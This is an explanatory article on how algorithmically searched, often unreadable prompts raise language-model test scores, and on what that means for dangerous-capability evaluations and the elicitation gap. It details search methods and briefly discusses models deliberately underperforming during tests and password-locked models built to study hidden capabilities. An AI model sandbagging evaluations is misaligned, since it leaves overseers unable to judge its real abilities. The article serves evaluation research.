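# Unreadable Optimized Prompts and the Underestimation of AI Capabilities

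## What it means to bring out a capability with a prompt

A language model's score on a task depends on its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. People usually write prompts in ordinary sentences. Since around 2020, researchers have also built search algorithms that try many prompts and keep the ones that score best, some of which are gibberish to a human reader. On some tests, models score higher with these unreadable prompts than with written instructions. This matters for AI safety because companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to release them and what safeguards they need. If a string that nobody would think to write can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts don't, those tests may underestimate what the models can do.

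One such string, "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory", comes from *RLPrompt* (2022), a paper on searching for prompts by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program gets a numerical reward for each attempt. The task was to sort articles from AG's News, a standard test collection, into four topics: world, sports, business and technology. The model was RoBERTa-large, a fill-in-the-blank model that Facebook released in 2019. The prompt consisted of a blank, the string and the article, in that order. RoBERTa-large assigned a probability to every word that might fill the blank, and the most probable of the four topic words counted as its answer. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) cites this string as an example of how an unnatural prompt can outperform carefully written instructions.

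The averages in *RLPrompt* support this, though the margin depends on which readable prompt is used for comparison. RoBERTa-large sorted 54.8% of the articles correctly with a full instruction that described the task and the four options, and 76.9% with just the word "News:" next to the blank. The five-token prompts that the search produced averaged 80.2%, about 25 points above the full instruction and three above the single word. The instruction probably did so badly because RoBERTa-large had no training in following instructions. The fair comparison is with the readable baseline, meaning the best score on the same task from any prompt that a person can understand, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm optimized it.

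This also happens on tasks other than sorting news. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) gives an example in which OPT-1.3b, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta, had to name the continent a place belongs to. The string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", inserted between the place and the answer, did better than sensible wordings such as "belongs to the continent of". Other prompts are only partly nonsensical. Wang and colleagues took a popular prompt that asks a model to work a problem out step by step, and deleted words until it read "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 81.5% with the original prompt and 86.7% with the shortened version.

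### Tokens, prompts and fixed models

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. RoBERTa-large has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one splits into several. The five tokens in the news string, "Staff", "Area", "Focus", "Hardware" and "Advisory", are all plain English words, but the sequence makes no sense. An unreadable string is a sequence of tokens that people cannot make sense of, whether a search found it or a random generator produced it.

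Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. After that the weights stay as they are unless somebody trains the model further. In symbols, the model gives each possible answer y a probability

P(y | z, x; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, x for the question and z for whatever else the prompt contains. Someone who can only send text to the model controls z and x, and has no influence on θ. When one prompt works better than another, the same fixed function is responding to two different inputs.

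z can contain worked examples. A user might show the model three articles with their correct topics and then a fourth without one, and the model will often continue the pattern. This is called in-context learning. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the model predicts the answer from K examples, x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, followed by the new question. The model's weights do not change, and the examples stop having an effect once they are removed from the prompt.

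Fine-tuning does change the weights, by continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples of the task. With sixteen training articles per topic, fine-tuning brought RoBERTa-large to 84.9% on the news task, higher than it scored with the searched prompts.

Soft prompts fall between prompting and fine-tuning. A model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. To make a soft prompt, researchers skip the tokens and adjust the input vectors directly by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train the model's weights. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any real token, so they can't be typed into a chat window. Soft prompts can outperform both human prompts and searched token strings, according to *Unnatural language processing*. But they are practically impossible to reuse on a different model, and training them usually requires access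 to the model's internals.

Finally, the software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, a scaffold might let the model run a program, include the error message in the next prompt, and ask for a corrected version. θ stays fixed here too, but the model gets many prompts in a row, and its own earlier output shapes most of them.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides

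A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers rely on the results when they make decisions about training and deployment (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*). A poor choice of prompts tends to produce scores that are too low, which may lead a company to release a dangerous model without safeguards. This error is worse than scoring a model too high, which may lead the company to delay a harmless product or add safeguards it doesn't need.

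Evaluators therefore put work into elicitation, which covers everything done after training to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They can also give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and pick the best, put it in a scaffold, or let several copies of it criticize one another. A person can read and explain all of these techniques. UK AISI estimates that the gains can match those from using five to twenty times more training compute.

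The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation reports and the score that better elicitation would reach. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats this as a problem of incomplete description, because a claim about what a model can do really describes a test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the capability. The audit cites Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, which observed that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed under better conditions.

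### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

Claiming that an evaluation missed a capability requires a definition of what it means for the model to have had it. Greenblatt and colleagues offer a definition that they call informal because they know of no rigorous alternative. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example, translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. A prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

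A capability is *hidden* from somebody when a prompt that brings it out exists but that person does not know the prompt. The same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor but known to the developer, or hidden from both but known to a user who happened to search for prompts.

To compare the definitions in symbols, let S(z) be the model's score with prompt z, τ the lowest score that counts as success, and R the set of reasonable prompts. The model exhibits the capability with prompt z if S(z) ≥ τ. It possesses the capability if S(z) ≥ τ for at least one z in R. The capability is hidden from an evaluator if at least one prompt in R scores τ or higher, but every prompt the evaluator knows scores below τ.

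Because the definition requires only "at least one" successful prompt, a single success shows that a model has a capability. Failed prompts cannot prove that the model lacks it, because an untested prompt might work and there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and a computer testing a million per second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Failures are still evidence that the model lacks the capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the tested prompts represent the untested ones.

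The definition doesn't require a reasonable prompt to be readable. A short unreadable string could well qualify, because five tokens of nonsense can hold far fewer answers than a dictionary can. It is more doubtful whether a long string qualifies if a search has tuned it against the test questions.

We know less about how often capabilities are hidden in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues say that only a few natural failures of elicitation are known. In one, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The researchers worry more about deliberate concealment. A company might hide a model's capabilities to mislead auditors, which they compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions, or a model might underperform on purpose during tests. Because natural cases are scarce, they built artificial ones called password-locked models, which perform well only when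 the prompt contains a chosen password.

The definition deliberately covers only what a person could exploit by sending prompts to a model through its developer's service. It leaves out abilities that no prompt brings out but a little fine-tuning would. Anyone who can download the model's weights could fine-tune it to bring out those abilities.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a capability is present only if the model's average score over a distribution of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even after small changes of wording. An ability that appears only with one exact string would fail this test. It might still count as "latent", the paper's term for capabilities that prompting or intervening in the model's internal processing can bring out. Capabilities that require training are "absent". The average is the right measure for a company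 that wants a dependable product, but the definition by Greenblatt and colleagues fits dangerous capabilities better, because a person with harmful aims needs only one working prompt and can share it.

The two standards give different results even among readable prompts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measured models on paraphrases of the same questions. Accuracy on the original wording was about the same as accuracy across the paraphrases. It was higher than when models had to be consistent across wordings, and lower than when success on any wording was enough. The gap was widest for models of middling strength and narrower, though still visible, for the strongest. The paper interprets the highest figure as a sign of knowledge that models have but do not retrieve reliably. However, extra attempts also give models more chances to guess correctly. On a test with four options per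 question, a model that guessed independently five times would choose the right answer at least once on 76% of the questions. The successful wording can also differ from question to question, so there may be no single prompt that produces that level of performance.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

One worry is that evaluations underestimate models because they never include unreadable prompts. This worry combines three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

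The most modest claim is that unreadable strings change what a model does. To test it, researchers can compare the model's output with the string, without it, and with other strings of the same length. A positive result doesn't show that the change is useful, because the string might make the answers worse or merely different.

A stronger claim, that unreadable strings raise performance above the readable baseline, requires a more careful experiment. A search may try thousands of strings and keep the best one, which will look good partly by chance. Researchers therefore need a held-out test set, a group of questions that they exclude from the search and use only once, to score the final prompt. They also need to put comparable effort into finding good readable prompts. On the news task, comparing only with the long instruction would have made the gain look about eight times as large as it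 did against "News:".

The important claim for safety is that such strings would raise current models' dangerous-capability scores above what evaluators already reach. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters and had to choose among four words. A current evaluation may give a far larger model a long task with tools, a scaffold and many attempts, and evaluators may also fine-tune the model. A string that improves on a plain instruction might add nothing to these techniques, or it might add something none of them supply. Evaluators could test this directly by adding a searched string to their best existing set-up and comparing scores with and without it on the same held-out tasks.

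## How unreadable strings are searched for

Before evaluators can add a searched string to a test, somebody has to find one. The search starts with a fixed model, a set of questions with known answers, and the model's vocabulary V. For a string of k tokens, the problem is to find

max S(z) over all z in V^k

where S(z) is the model's average score on those questions with the string z in the prompt. There are |V|^k strings to choose from. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama 3's, that comes to 128,000²⁰, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁰². The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

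No known shortcut always finds the best string, and there probably isn't one. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a good enough prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete. A fast general method for it would also solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. The result holds even when there is only one question to answer. The proof uses a transformer built for the purpose, so it describes the worst case, and good prompts for ordinary trained models may be easier to find. Still, practical searches are heuristics that return the best string they found, with no indication of how much better the best possible string would be.

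Most search methods start with a string, make small changes, and keep the changes that help. They differ mainly in how they choose which changes to try, and that depends on how much of the model's inner workings the searcher can see.

### Gradient-guided replacement: AutoPrompt

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) studied what RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT, had learned before any fine-tuning. One task was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The prompt consisted of the sentence, a few slots that the search filled with the same tokens for every review, and a blank for the model to fill. The best string the search found for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

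AutoPrompt needs labelled examples, a template that fixes where the slots go, and full access to the model. Every slot starts with the same placeholder, and the search changes one slot at a time. Testing every token in RoBERTa's vocabulary in a single slot would mean running the model about 50,000 times on each batch of examples, so AutoPrompt first uses the gradient to shortlist candidates.

The model represents the token in the slot as a vector, e_old. The gradient g is another vector of the same length. It gives the rate at which the logarithm of the right answer's probability would rise if each number in e_old increased slightly. For any replacement token with vector e_new, the first-order estimate of the effect is

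change in log-probability ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Since e_old · g is the same for every candidate, ranking the whole vocabulary only takes the products e_new · g. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass supply g, and the products themselves are cheap.

The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while replacing a token moves the vector a long way. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses a related search, states as an assumption that the gradient predicts the effect of a real swap. AutoPrompt therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist, which had 10 or 100 tokens in the experiments on reviews. It then puts each shortlisted token into the slot, runs the model on a separate batch of examples, and keeps the token that gives the right answers the highest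 probability.

To illustrate one swap with invented numbers, suppose that vectors have only two entries, the slot holds "was", the right answer currently has a probability of 0.30, and g = (1, −0.5). The shortlist is limited to two tokens.

| Token | Vector | Vector · g | Estimated change in log-probability | Probability of right answer when tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was (current) | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
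| Clone | (0.9, −0.3) | 1.05 | +1.15 | 0.35 |
| totally | (0.3, −0.6) | 0.60 | +0.70 | 0.50 |
| film | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.50 | +0.60 | not tried |
| blue | (−0.4, 0.5) | −0.65 | −0.55 | not tried |

"Clone" has the best estimate, a probability of about 95% for the right answer. Running the model with "Clone" in the slot gives only 35%. "Totally" reaches 50%, so the search keeps it. "Film" might have done better still, but it missed the shortlist, so the search never tests it.

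The search repeats this for many rounds. In the version described in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), the program picks a slot at random each time and keeps a replacement only if it improves on the current string. Shin and colleagues also tested the string on a third group of questions after every round. The output is the string that did best on this group during the search.

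For sentiment, AutoPrompt also chose which words in the blank would count as "positive" or "negative". Its words for positive included "marvelous" but also "Cris" and "philanthrop". Counting three words per class instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while lengthening the string made little difference. The handwritten prompt used for comparison had only one word per class, so some of AutoPrompt's advantage probably came from the words it counted as answers.

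Shin and colleagues also searched for strings that would draw facts out of the models, with a separate string for each type of fact. To get a musician's genre, they put "fireplacemade antique son alto" after the musician's name. A string that contained common answers could score well by suggesting them, so they banned proper nouns and every token that appeared as an answer in the training data. Without a ban like this, a searched string could fail the requirement that a reasonable prompt not supply the ability itself.

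The method needed a lot of computation for its time. Trying the different settings on film reviews took two days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with models of at most 355 million parameters. The method was also sometimes brittle. Shin and colleagues attributed this to the greedy search, which takes the best swap available at each step, even if a worse one would have led to a better string later. When one answer was much more common than the others in the training data, the strings often just made that answer more likely.

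*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods that use gradients in other ways. In each round, greedy coordinate gradient tests a random sample of shortlisted token swaps at different positions and keeps the best one. PEZ starts from a soft prompt. At every step it finds the real tokens nearest to the current vectors, computes the gradient there, and uses it to adjust the vectors. Finding the nearest tokens only once, after training, works badly. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a good soft prompt lost much of its performance that way.

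### A network that writes strings: RLPrompt

*RLPrompt* trains a small network to write strings for a much larger model, and it needs no gradients from the larger model. The small network consists of distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and an added layer with 3.1 million parameters. Training changes only the added layer.

The network writes a string of two or five tokens, one token at a time. For each possible next token, it estimates Q, the expected reward of the finished string if that token comes next. It then picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). Tokens with higher estimates are picked more often, and a larger α makes the probabilities more even. Once the string is complete, the larger model answers the training questions with it, and the program computes a reward. Training then moves the network's estimates toward the rewards its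 strings received. This method is called soft Q-learning.

For classification, the reward depends on the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most probable wrong one. The program multiplies the gap by 200 if the model chose correctly and by 180 if it did not. For an article about sports, if the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.60 and "World" 0.30, the reward is 200 × 0.30 = 60. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is 180 × (−0.30) = −54. If the reward were only the probability of the right answer, the network might find strings that push the model toward one class whatever the article says. The program averages the reward over all the training examples. It also compares each string with the others in its batch, so that the network learns from differences between strings.

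The search used only sixteen labelled examples per class for training and sixteen for validation, but it tried many strings. For five-token strings, the network trained for 12,000 steps with 16 strings each, or 192,000 in total, some of them possibly repeats. On the news task, with 64 training articles, that amounts to about 12 million classifications. With RoBERTa-large, this took around four hours on a single GPU. At the end, the researchers kept the strings with the highest validation accuracy and threw away the added layer.

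### Deleting tokens from ordinary examples: PromptQuine

Wang and colleagues' method, PromptQuine, starts with a readable prompt made of a few worked examples of the task and deletes tokens until the remaining prompt works better than the original. It never adds or reorders tokens.

A string of ones and zeros, called a mask, records which tokens remain. If each colon counts as a token, the mask 101010101 keeps every other token of the invented prompt "Article: Stocks fell sharply today Answer: Business", leaving "Article Stocks sharply Answer Business". A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ masks, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 200 tokens. That is still far too many to test, but every candidate contains only text that someone chose for the task.

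PromptQuine searches the masks with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The mask is the genotype and the text it produces is the phenotype. The population starts as 30 copies of the complete prompt. To produce an offspring, the program draws a fifth of the population at random, copies the fittest mask among them, and deletes one to four more tokens. When it has 50 offspring, the 30 fittest become the new population. This version discards the parents even if they scored higher than their offspring, which keeps copies of one early high-scoring mask from filling the population. The search ends after 10,000 prompts, or sooner if the average prompt becomes shorter than 15 tokens.

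Fitness is the same reward that RLPrompt uses, computed on eight labelled examples per class. Scoring prompts on so few examples takes little compute but is unreliable, so after the search the program takes the fittest 5 or 10% of all the prompts it tried, measures their accuracy on 200 validation questions, and returns the most accurate one. On a four-class task with 10,000 prompts, the search needs about 320,000 classifications, and re-ranking the top 5% adds another 100,000.

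Wang and colleagues tested a simpler search that deletes one token at a time whenever that raises the score. On a task where the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, changing the order of the deletions made the search stop at different prompts with quite different accuracy. Evidently, many prompts that no single deletion improves are still far from the best available. A variant called TAPruning works through the prompt from left to right and also accepts deletions that lower the score, as long as the score stays above about 96% of the best so far. It is fast and often comes close to PromptQuine. Random deletion did much worse, and the gap widened as the starting prompt grew longer.

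### Why the results are unreadable

None of these searches rewards readability. Almost every sequence of tokens is nonsense, so a search that optimizes only the score will usually end at nonsense, unless readable strings score much better than the rest. An ordinary search for a question q that leads to an answer a minimizes −log P(a | q), which is small when the model assigns the answer a high probability given the question. Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that the objective should also include −log P(q), which is small when q itself is likely as a piece of text, and so favors readable questions.

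RLPrompt's strings may also be strange because its network misjudges some tokens. The network has to estimate a value for every token in the vocabulary from a fairly short list of numbers. With 50,272 tokens and 768 numbers, as in the setup that *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) examined, the estimates can't all be accurate. Training corrects the errors mainly for tokens that the network picks often. Some of the many thousands it rarely picks end up with values that are much too high, and the network then wastes attempts on them. If this is right, some of the strangeness comes from the search and has little to do with what the prompted model responds to best.

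Choi and colleagues' remedy, PIN, considers only the 10,000 tokens that a language model ranks as most likely at each position, and gives most of those a probability of zero. They report more natural prompts and better results. However, when Wang and colleagues ran PIN and RLPrompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PIN scored about 3 points lower on one task and 7 points lower on another.

A more general remedy is a fluency penalty. Shi and colleagues searched for prompts for GPT-2 large by minimizing

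−λ_task log P(right answer | prompt, question) − λ_fluency log P(prompt)

where the two weights λ add up to 1. To measure readability they used perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it. A fluency weight of only 0.003 cut the average perplexity on film reviews from about 900,000 to 19,000, and accuracy rose slightly. It rose on product reviews and news as well. An average perplexity of 19,000 is still nothing like ordinary prose, but some of the individual prompts were quite readable. For film reviews, one search without the penalty found a string containing "disgusting" and "Rated jer", with a perplexity above a million. A search with the penalty found the words 'Kubrick, "The Shining', with a perplexity of 13 and practically the same accuracy.

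Other attempts to make prompts fluent lowered the score. On a task where GPT-2-xl rewrote reviews to change their sentiment, *RLPrompt* restricted its network to more likely tokens. The prompts' perplexity fell from 254,000 to 82, but the rewritten reviews kept much less of the original content. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) looked for strings that would have the same effect as a given prompt. Penalizing disfluent strings led to fewer strange tokens, but the strings matched the original prompt's effect less closely.

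These results are less contradictory than they look. A readability penalty cannot raise the highest score any string can get on the search questions. If adding one improves accuracy, the search without it must have either missed better strings or found strings that overfit those questions and did worse on new ones. A light penalty can help with both problems by steering the search away from some of the nonsense, though a strict limit may rule out the best strings. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so they don't establish how much requiring readability lowers accuracy in general.

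Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared the approaches on fact recall, using a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on general-knowledge questions. For each of 371 answers, the search had to find a question of about ten tokens that would make the model give that answer. Greedy coordinate gradient without a fluency term often found strings that made the answer more likely than the real question did, but the strings were gibberish. With the fluency term, the answers were about as likely as with the real questions, but the strings still read badly. Their own method starts from a question written by a model trained to work backward from the answer. It then makes random replacements, insertions and deletions, and accepts or rejects them based on the likelihood of the answer and the fluency of the question. This method produced the most fluent questions, but they made the answers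 slightly less likely than the real questions did. The comparison is only weak evidence about hidden knowledge, because each search was given the target answer and could work hints about it into the string.

### Optimizers that write readable prompts

A search can also be designed not to propose gibberish. GrIPS edits a written instruction by inserting, deleting and substituting words. Other methods have a language model write the new versions, and the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists several. EvoPrompt combines and varies a population of instructions, and Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to vary them. ProTeGi asks for a written criticism of the current prompt and revises the prompt accordingly. Such criticisms are called "textual gradients", but they only loosely resemble real gradients. In *Textual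 Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not explain how.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the stronger optimizers that produce readable prompts, and it works on anything from a single prompt to a system with several prompts and tools. In each round, GEPA runs one of its current prompts on a small batch of training questions and records the model's reasoning, its answers, and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message. A language model then uses these records to work out what went wrong and rewrite the instruction. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to its pool of prompts.

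GEPA chooses which prompt to revise at random, with probability proportional to the number of validation questions each prompt does best on. Suppose one prompt does best on eight of ten questions and another does best on the remaining two. GEPA keeps both and picks the second a fifth of the time, because it may contain a useful idea that the first lacks, even though its average is lower. In a test on four tasks, this roughly doubled the improvement compared with always revising the prompt with the best average.

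One of the tasks was HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require information from more than one document. The system looks up a first document, summarizes it, and then writes a second search query. The starting instruction was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned it into a page of advice on how to find what the first document left out, with a warning not to rephrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. A person can read this prompt, see why it might help, and check whether it gives away answers.

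GEPA also makes far fewer attempts than RLPrompt. With Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, it used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs (attempts at a single question) per task, most of them for validation. A five-token RLPrompt search on the news task takes about 12 million classifications, although each takes much less computation than a run with several steps. GEPA needs fewer attempts because each failure gives the rewriting model something specific to correct, whereas RLPrompt's network receives only a number.

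*Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for readable system prompts that appeared unrelated to the task, excluding task descriptions, subject vocabulary and common cues to reason carefully. Some of the prompts it found still raised accuracy considerably. A readable baseline that includes only sensible instructions may therefore be too low, and some of gibberish's apparent advantage may be available in plain English.

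### Who can run these searches

AutoPrompt, greedy coordinate gradient and PEZ need gradients, and computing those requires the model's weights. Developers can run these methods on their own models, and anyone can run them on a model with downloadable weights, but outside users of a closed model can't. *LatentPrompt* (2025) cites both this requirement and the fact that researchers mainly demonstrated AutoPrompt on small models as limits on its use with large ones.

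RLPrompt and PromptQuine treat the model as a black box, but for classification their rewards use the probabilities of the possible answers. They therefore work as published only if the model's provider returns those probabilities. Without them, the search could use plain accuracy, a much coarser signal. On 32 examples, accuracy can take only 33 values, so changing one token will often leave it unchanged. The probabilities shift a little with almost every change, so the search can use them to detect small improvements.

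TAPruning, GEPA and the other readable optimizers need only the model's answers and a way to score them. TAPruning is the important case here, because it can produce unreadable prompts for a closed model at moderate cost. Wang and colleagues timed several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one A100, a GPU for data centers:

| Method | Typical result | Needed from the model | Time, subjective or objective | Time, news topics |
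|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt | unreadable | answer probabilities | 12 hours | 33 hours |
| PromptQuine | unreadable | answer probabilities | 4–18 minutes | 35–51 minutes |
| TAPruning | unreadable | answers | 4.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| EvoPrompt | readable | answers | 18 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Promptbreeder | readable | answers | 28 minutes | 35 minutes |

The last two used GPT-4o to write new prompts and spent much of their time waiting for it. The deletion times are for short starting prompts. PromptQuine could take days on a prompt with four examples per class and about 4,000 tokens. All of these tasks also have one-word answers that a program can check instantly. If a single attempt takes an agent an hour, or an expert has to grade it, even GEPA's few thousand runs become expensive, and most evaluators couldn't test 10,000 prompts with dozens of attempts each.

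Someone without access to a closed model's gradients or probabilities could run the search on an open model and try the resulting string on the closed one. *RLPrompt* found that its strings often kept much of their effect when moved between versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, especially from smaller models to larger ones. Readable prompts can transfer too. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3 8B and tried them on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, which improved about three quarters as much as it did with prompts optimized on it directly.

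## How much searched strings raise test scores

On the news task, a searched string scored 25 points higher than one readable prompt and 3 points higher than another. Many published gains also shrink when measured against the best readable score on each task.

### Early results on RoBERTa and GPT-2

The first searched strings often did worse than handwritten prompts. *RLPrompt* compared several methods using RoBERTa-large on seven classification tasks, six on the sentiment of reviews and one the news task. With 16 labelled training examples per class, AutoPrompt's strings averaged 56.7%, while short handwritten prompts averaged 68.6%. AutoPrompt had done better with larger training sets, so its average here probably understates what it can do.

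RLPrompt's five-token strings averaged 75.8%, about 7 points above the handwritten prompts. But other readable prompts beat the handwritten ones on most tasks. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, a full instruction reached 89.0% and the short handwritten prompt only 82.8%. Worked examples were the best readable option on four tasks, and GrIPS, which edits written instructions, was the best on another. The best readable scores on each task average 73.7%, which reduces the gain to 2.1 points. The strings were ahead by 1 to 5.5 points on six tasks and behind by 4.6 points on the seventh, where the model guessed the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Picking the best of four readable methods by their test scores slightly favors the readable side, so the true gain may be slightly larger.

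The paper's results table wrongly lists the instructions' average score as 58.5%. The seven scores in that row average 66.7%.

The strings also beat fine-tuning on average. Fine-tuning with the same few examples averaged 69.5%, though it did better than the strings on two of the tasks. It was unreliable with so little data, and on one set of film reviews its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

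The apparent gain also depended on which words counted as answers. The handwritten prompt for SST-2 scored 82.8% when the two possible answers were "terrible" and "great", but 76.8% when they were "negative" and "positive". The searched strings stayed between 91% and 93% because the search could adapt to the answer words it was given. Someone who had tried only one handwritten prompt with the second pair of words would have measured a gain of 15 points, compared with a gain of 3.5 points over the full instruction.

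*RLPrompt* tested searched strings by having GPT-2-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters, rewrite Yelp reviews. The main score combined how much of the content survived, whether the sentiment changed, and whether the result was fluent. The searched strings scored 61.4, while three handwritten prompts averaged 53.4 with a standard deviation of 7.9. Given that average and spread, the best handwritten prompt must have scored at least 58, so the searched strings beat it by at most about 3.5 points.

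On SST-2, two-token strings found using RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large. Strings found using GPT-2 medium, which predicts the next word instead of filling in blanks, scored 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, nearly the same as the 90.7% for RoBERTa-large's own strings. Strings transferred less reliably to smaller models. Those found using GPT-2 large scored 88.1% on that model but only 69.6% on GPT-2 small.

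In the better transfers, the strings kept most of their score, but they scored only about 1 point higher than a written instruction, which reached 89.0% on RoBERTa-large.

### Pruned examples on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Meta trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, so readable prompts should work better on it than on RoBERTa or GPT-2. Wang and colleagues compared prompts on it across six classification tasks. An ordinary, unoptimized prompt with one randomly chosen worked example per class averaged 69.6%, while the gibberish strings from RLPrompt, an older method, averaged 67.5%.

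PromptQuine, which deletes tokens from the worked examples, averaged 77.5%. That is 7.9 points above the prompt it started from, but only 1.7 above the 75.8% that Promptbreeder reached with readable instructions. With four examples per class, PromptQuine rose to 81.3%, while Promptbreeder fell to 75.2%.

The comparison is stricter if each task gets its best readable score, whichever method produced it and however many examples the prompt contained:

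| Task | Test questions | Best readable prompt | PromptQuine, one example per class | PromptQuine, four examples per class | Gain with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1,800 | 96.0% | 96.2% | 96.4% | +0.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 2,000 | 84.1% | 86.5% | 93.1% | +9.0 |
| News topics | 7,600 | 88.6% | 89.2% | 89.4% | +0.8 |
| Yelp star ratings | 50,000 | 61.9% | 59.7% | 64.3% | +2.4 |
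| Inference (SNLI) | 10,000 | 68.2% | 69.2% | 78.6% | +10.4 |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 60,000 | 65.0% | 64.2% | 66.2% | +1.2 |
| Average | | 77.3% | 77.5% | 81.3% | +4.0 |

With one example per class, the gain almost disappears. With four examples per class, the gain is 4 points, mostly from two tasks: telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

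These two gains are large, and the test sets are big enough that luck with the questions can't explain them. But the gains may not have required unreadable prompts, because the readable methods did not get an equivalent search. Wang and colleagues allowed PromptQuine to try up to 100,000 versions of a prompt with four examples per class, although most searches converged within about 10,000. For Promptbreeder, they optimized an instruction and attached it to a set of worked examples, which it apparently could not adjust the way PromptQuine could. They also had to rebuild Promptbreeder from its published description because the original code was unavailable, which they acknowledge may have biased the comparison slightly.

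A cheap readable alternative would be to draw several random sets of examples and keep the best. The ordinary prompts varied a good deal with the examples they happened to contain, with a standard deviation of about 6 points on Yelp and 7 on Yahoo. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of five draws is

average + 1.16 × standard deviation

Across the six tasks, this comes to about 74%, compared with 69.6% for an average draw. Trying five sets of readable examples should therefore give about half of PromptQuine's improvement over the ordinary prompt, or somewhat less if the validation questions sometimes lead to choosing the wrong set.

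Much of the improvement also came from changes that probably left the prompts readable. Wang and colleagues tested a greedy version of pruning that at each step tries every possible deletion and makes the best one, stopping when none helps. It removed 8.7% of the tokens on average and scored 75.3%. PromptQuine removed 52.9% of the tokens and scored 2.2 points higher. A prompt that has lost about one token in twelve may be missing a colon or article, but a person can usually follow it.

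The gain comes from searching for deletions that raise the score, not from deleting tokens in itself. LLMLingua and LLMLingua2, which shorten prompts to save computation, also leave broken text, but they averaged 68.1% and 55.7%, both below the original prompt's score.

### Sensitivity to the template

A pruned prompt's score still depends on details that the search doesn't change. Wang and colleagues repeated the PromptQuine search with three templates that differed only in things like labels, separators, spacing and minor wording. On SNLI, the average score after pruning was 60.8% with the worst template and 75.1% with the best. This 14.3-point gap is about twice the gain from pruning the ordinary prompt on the original template, which raised the score from 61.9% to 69.2%.

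This makes the large SNLI gain harder to interpret. Other templates might have raised the readable prompts' scores too, but the experiment varied the template only for pruned prompts, so we can't tell by how much. The template mattered less on the other tasks, where the range across templates was 2.6 points on a multiple-choice test and 2.5 points or less on rewriting reviews.

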